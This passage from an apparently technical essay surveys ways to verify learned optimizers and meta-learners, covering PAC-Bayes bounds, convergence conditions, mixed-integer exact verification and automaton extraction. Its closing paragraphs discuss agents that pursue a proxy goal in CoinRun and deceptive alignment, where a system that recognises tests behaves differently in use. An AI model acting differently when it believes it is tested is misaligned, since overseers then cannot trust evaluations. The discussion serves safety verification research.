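FISTA, a standard hand-written method, reached −1.6 dB. The guarantees for the first three optimizers are far better than that, but the one for LISTA is useless. Sambharya and Stellato attribute this to LISTA's many weights, which make the penalty large and hard to reduce. TiLISTA also has many weights, but they centred the prior for its matrix on a precomputed solution, so the matrix probably needed to change little during training.

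They also tested MAML, a meta-learning method in which the outer loop learns starting weights for ordinary gradient descent. Each task was to fit a sine curve from five points. After ten steps, the squared error was at most 0.158 on 90% of new tasks, below the guaranteed limit of 0.447. A network trained on the same curves without meta-learning had an error of 4.342. They could not give a guarantee covering 95% of tasks, because the bound on the failure rate never fell below 5%.

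These guarantees apply to the average over random weights, so they don't hold for an engineer who deploys one fixed set of weights. If new problems are easy to generate, she may do better to freeze the weights and count failures on fresh problems. If the algorithm handled a thousand sine curves without a failure, she could be 99.99% confident that its failure rate is below 1%, without randomizing the weights. PAC-Bayes is more useful when data are scarce and she has to use the same problems for both training and the guarantee.

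Both methods require the problems to be independent. Sambharya and colleagues object that this is often unrealistic, for example in control, where each problem depends on the last. In their quadcopter test, Sambharya and Stellato pooled problems from many simulated flights and drew from the pool at random, which makes the draws independent. In a real flight, however, one bad solution could lead to a run of unusual problems.

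### Convergence with high probability

An engineer can't count failures to converge, because convergence depends on what happens after infinitely many steps. Sucker and Ochs (2024), in *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize*, look instead for properties of a run that together imply convergence. Let $z_t$ be the optimizer's position after $t$ steps and $f$ the loss. For smooth losses, the conditions are:

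- **Sufficient descent:** $f(z_{t+1})+a\|z_{t+1}-z_t\|^2\le f(z_t)$ for some fixed $a>0$, so longer steps have to lower the loss more.
- **Relative error:** $\|\nabla f(z_{t+1})\|\le b\,\|z_{t+1}-z_t\|$ for some fixed $b$, so the steps can't become tiny while the gradient is still large.
- **Boundedness:** the positions stay within some fixed distance of the origin.

An existing theorem shows that a run with all three properties converges to a critical point, where the gradient is zero. The share of runs that converge is therefore at least as large as the share with these properties. If 80% of training runs have the properties and the PAC-Bayes penalty is 5 percentage points, at least 75% of new runs should converge.

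The proof assumes that the problems are drawn independently from one distribution. Each step may depend only on the current state (which can include the optimizer's memory), the problem and fresh randomness. The loss must be continuous wherever it is finite, and must satisfy the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out certain pathological shapes and holds for most losses used in practice. The proof does not otherwise restrict the optimizer's updates.

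Sucker and Ochs trained one optimizer on quadratic problems with 200 variables and another to train a small neural network with 351 parameters. The bound guaranteed convergence on about 75% of the quadratic problems and 92% of the network-training problems. The first optimizer actually converged on considerably more of the quadratic problems, since many runs converged without satisfying the conditions. Both optimizers made faster progress than their hand-written baselines, heavy-ball momentum and Adam.

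These percentages depend on conditions that must hold at every step, but the researchers could observe only finitely many steps. They acknowledge this, but the problem is worse for relative error than for descent. In any finite run without a zero-length step, some value of $b$ is large enough to satisfy the relative error condition, so on the quadratic problems they took $b$ from the run itself and tested only for descent.

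An optimizer can pass the descent test at every step without converging to a minimum. Suppose an optimizer for $f(x)=x^2/2$ visits 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, halving its distance to 1 each time. It passes the test with $a=1$ at every step, but it converges to 1, where the gradient is 1, instead of to the minimum at 0. A value of $b=1{,}025$ is large enough for the first ten steps, but the required value roughly doubles with every further step, so no fixed $b$ works for the whole run. A stricter test would fix $b$ in advance and count any run that requires a larger value as a failure.

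### Searching for the worst input

Exact methods look for the worst problem in a stated set instead of sampling from it. Ranjan, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Verification of First-Order Methods via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, do this for algorithms whose steps consist of linear operations and simple switches. Suppose one step computes $w=\max(0,\theta)$, where $\theta$ lies between $-M$ and $M$. A solver can represent this exactly with a variable $\omega$ that is either 0 or 1:

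$$w\ge 0,\qquad w\ge\theta,\qquad w\le M\omega,\qquad w\le\theta+M(1-\omega).$$

If $\omega=1$, these constraints force $w=\theta$, and if $\omega=0$, they force $w=0$. The researchers write out a fixed number of steps this way, treat the problem data as unknowns within stated limits, and use the solver to maximize the change that the last step makes. This change is zero at a solution. If the maximum is below the tolerance, the algorithm is close enough to a solution on every problem in the set.

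With 20 variables, three possible pieces per variable and 40 steps, the solver has to rule out more than $10^{381}$ combinations of switch settings. It discards large groups of them at once by calculating limits that no member of the group can exceed. A direct encoding reached only 15 steps in two hours. Tightening the limits on each variable and starting from the worst case found for one step fewer extended this to 40 steps.

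| Task | Size | Most steps verified |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse signal recovery | 15 or 20 variables | 40 |
| Shipping goods through a network | 63 links | 70 |
| Quadcopter control | 12-number state, 3 of them varying | 50 |

Each search could run for up to two hours on 20 processor cores, and the solver could stop once it had determined the worst case to within 5%. For sparse recovery, the verified worst case was about a hundredth of the one from performance estimation, the worst-case calculation that Sambharya and colleagues build into training. The computation needed for performance estimation doesn't grow with the number of variables, but 70 steps took nearly an hour in Sambharya and Stellato's tests.

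Ranjan and colleagues tested only hand-written algorithms. Their encoding would also fit ALISTA, whose learned thresholds and step sizes are constant after training. But ten steps of the 512-variable version contain 5,120 threshold operations, compared with 800 in the largest sparse-recovery test. The encoding doesn't fit optimizers built from LSTMs, because an LSTM multiplies changing quantities together and uses smooth curves instead of straight pieces.

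### Verifying recurrent networks

A memory-based meta-learner applies the same update at every step, so a verifier can treat a lifetime of 100 pulls as one network with 100 successive copies of the update. Ranjan and colleagues note that networks with even tens of layers are still hard to verify. For an LSTM, a verifier usually has to replace the smooth activation functions with upper and lower bounds, and the approximation error can build up over a lifetime.

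For example, suppose a memory number $s$ lies between −1 and 1 and the update is $s-0.5s$. The true range halves at each step. A crude verifier that calculates limits for $s$ and $0.5s$ separately gets a range from −1.5 to 1.5 after one step, because it treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. After ten steps, the true range is ±0.001 and the calculated one is ±58. These limits are still correct, but too wide to prove anything about which lever the network will choose.

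A verifier can cover lifetimes of any length by finding an invariant, a set of memory states that includes the starting state and that no input can make the network leave. If the network behaves acceptably in every state in the set, it will behave acceptably throughout any lifetime. Such a set is hard to find because it must contain every reachable state while excluding any state in which the network behaves unacceptably.

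A verifier can check every possible history when lifetimes are short and there are few possible inputs. For example, it could check the bandit player's choice after one lever has won all 20 of its pulls and the other has lost all 20. Those 40 pulls can occur in about 138 billion orders. Because many orders share their first pulls, a computer could check them all with about 540 billion network updates, which would take about six days at a million updates per second. A full lifetime of 100 pulls has far too many possible histories to check this way.

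A verifier can go further if many histories lead to equivalent states. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each input. An inspector can try to extract one from a recurrent network:

1. Choose a finite set of inputs. For the bandit player, these are a win or a loss on each lever.
2. Feed the network many short histories, and group those after which it responds alike to every continuation tested.
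3. Make each group a state, and record which group each further input leads to.
4. Search for a history on which the automaton and the network disagree. If one turns up, split a group and repeat.

A computer can then check a property in every state of the automaton. The result holds for the network only if the network and the automaton agree on all histories, and step 4 usually tests only some of them. If the inspector tries 1,000 random histories and finds no disagreement, she can again conclude only that the failure rate is below 0.3% for histories of that kind.

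Extracting an automaton suits networks that track something simple. Allchin's task of tracking whether the number of 1s is even needs only two states. A bandit player that keeps four tallies needs about 4.6 million states for 100 pulls, and no finite automaton can keep exact tallies if the number of pulls is unlimited. The recurrent networks that Mikulik and colleagues and Kuo and colleagues studied also kept redundant information, so an exact automaton for such a network could be much larger. The inspector could merge states whose choice probabilities are within 1% of each other, but small differences may grow later in the lifetime. With the XLand agent, which receives a new image at each of 900 steps, she couldn't even list the possible inputs. These methods therefore work for small bandits and toy machines, but not for the meta-learners that would be most useful to verify.

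### When the tasks change

A sampling bound applies only to the distribution the test problems came from. If 5% of future problems come from a source the test didn't cover, and the algorithm might fail on all of them, a 0.3% limit on the failure rate becomes 5.3%. If the test covered every kind of future problem, the new limit depends on how much their proportions change. When no kind becomes more than ten times as common, the failure rate can't rise above 3%.

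In *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, Ranjan, Park and Stellato (2026) build some protection against such changes into the bound. They learn step sizes and momentum values that do well on the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data. The distance measures how much the optimizer's runs would have to change, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Their method amounts to ordinary training on average performance when the set distance is near zero, and to designing for the worst possible problem when it is very large.

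Ranjan and colleagues prove that a suitable distance makes the bound hold for the true distribution with high probability, and for other distributions that are also close enough to the training data. But the distance in the theorem shrinks very slowly as the number of training problems $N$ grows, roughly as $N^{-1/q}$. For one step of a smooth problem, $q$ is 8, so halving the distance takes 256 times as many problems. For ten steps, $q$ is 89, and halving it takes about $6\times10^{26}$ times as many. In their experiments, they chose the distance by cross-validation instead. They report good results under changed conditions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a distance chosen this way is large enough.

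Failure rates are harder to bound in open-ended training, such as XLand's, because the task distribution shifts with the agent's performance. An engineer can freeze the agent, draw 1,000 tasks from a fixed generator and bound its failures on that generator. The bound no longer applies once training resumes, and it doesn't cover kinds of task that the generator can't produce. Worst-case verification doesn't depend on how common each problem is, but it also covers only a stated set of problems. Ranjan and colleagues' shipping result, for example, holds for demands between 6 and 7 units at each destination, and a process designed to keep producing new tasks would soon produce some outside such limits.

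### Goals and other properties without a formal statement

All these methods need a rule that a computer can apply to a run, such as "the error is above 0.01 after ten steps". Nobody has such a rule for whether an agent is pursuing the coin in CoinRun. An engineer could use "the agent reaches the coin" and test 1,000 levels with the coin in its usual place at the right end. An agent that only runs to the right would pass, and the 0.3% limit on its failure rate would be correct. It would also pass an exact search over every level of that kind.

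She can learn more from levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour. If the agent goes for the coin on 1,000 random levels of this kind, she can bound how often it would fail to do so on similar levels. A third goal might still explain the same behaviour.

Sucker and Ochs also couldn't observe the property they wanted, which was convergence, but they had a theorem that derives it from conditions on each step. A similar theorem about an agent's goal would need conditions on the agent's internal computations, and inspectors would first have to identify which computations determine the goal.

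Deceptive alignment would also undermine the sampling, because problems that the system identifies as tests don't represent the ones it receives in use. A thousand successes would then bound only its failure rate on such test problems.
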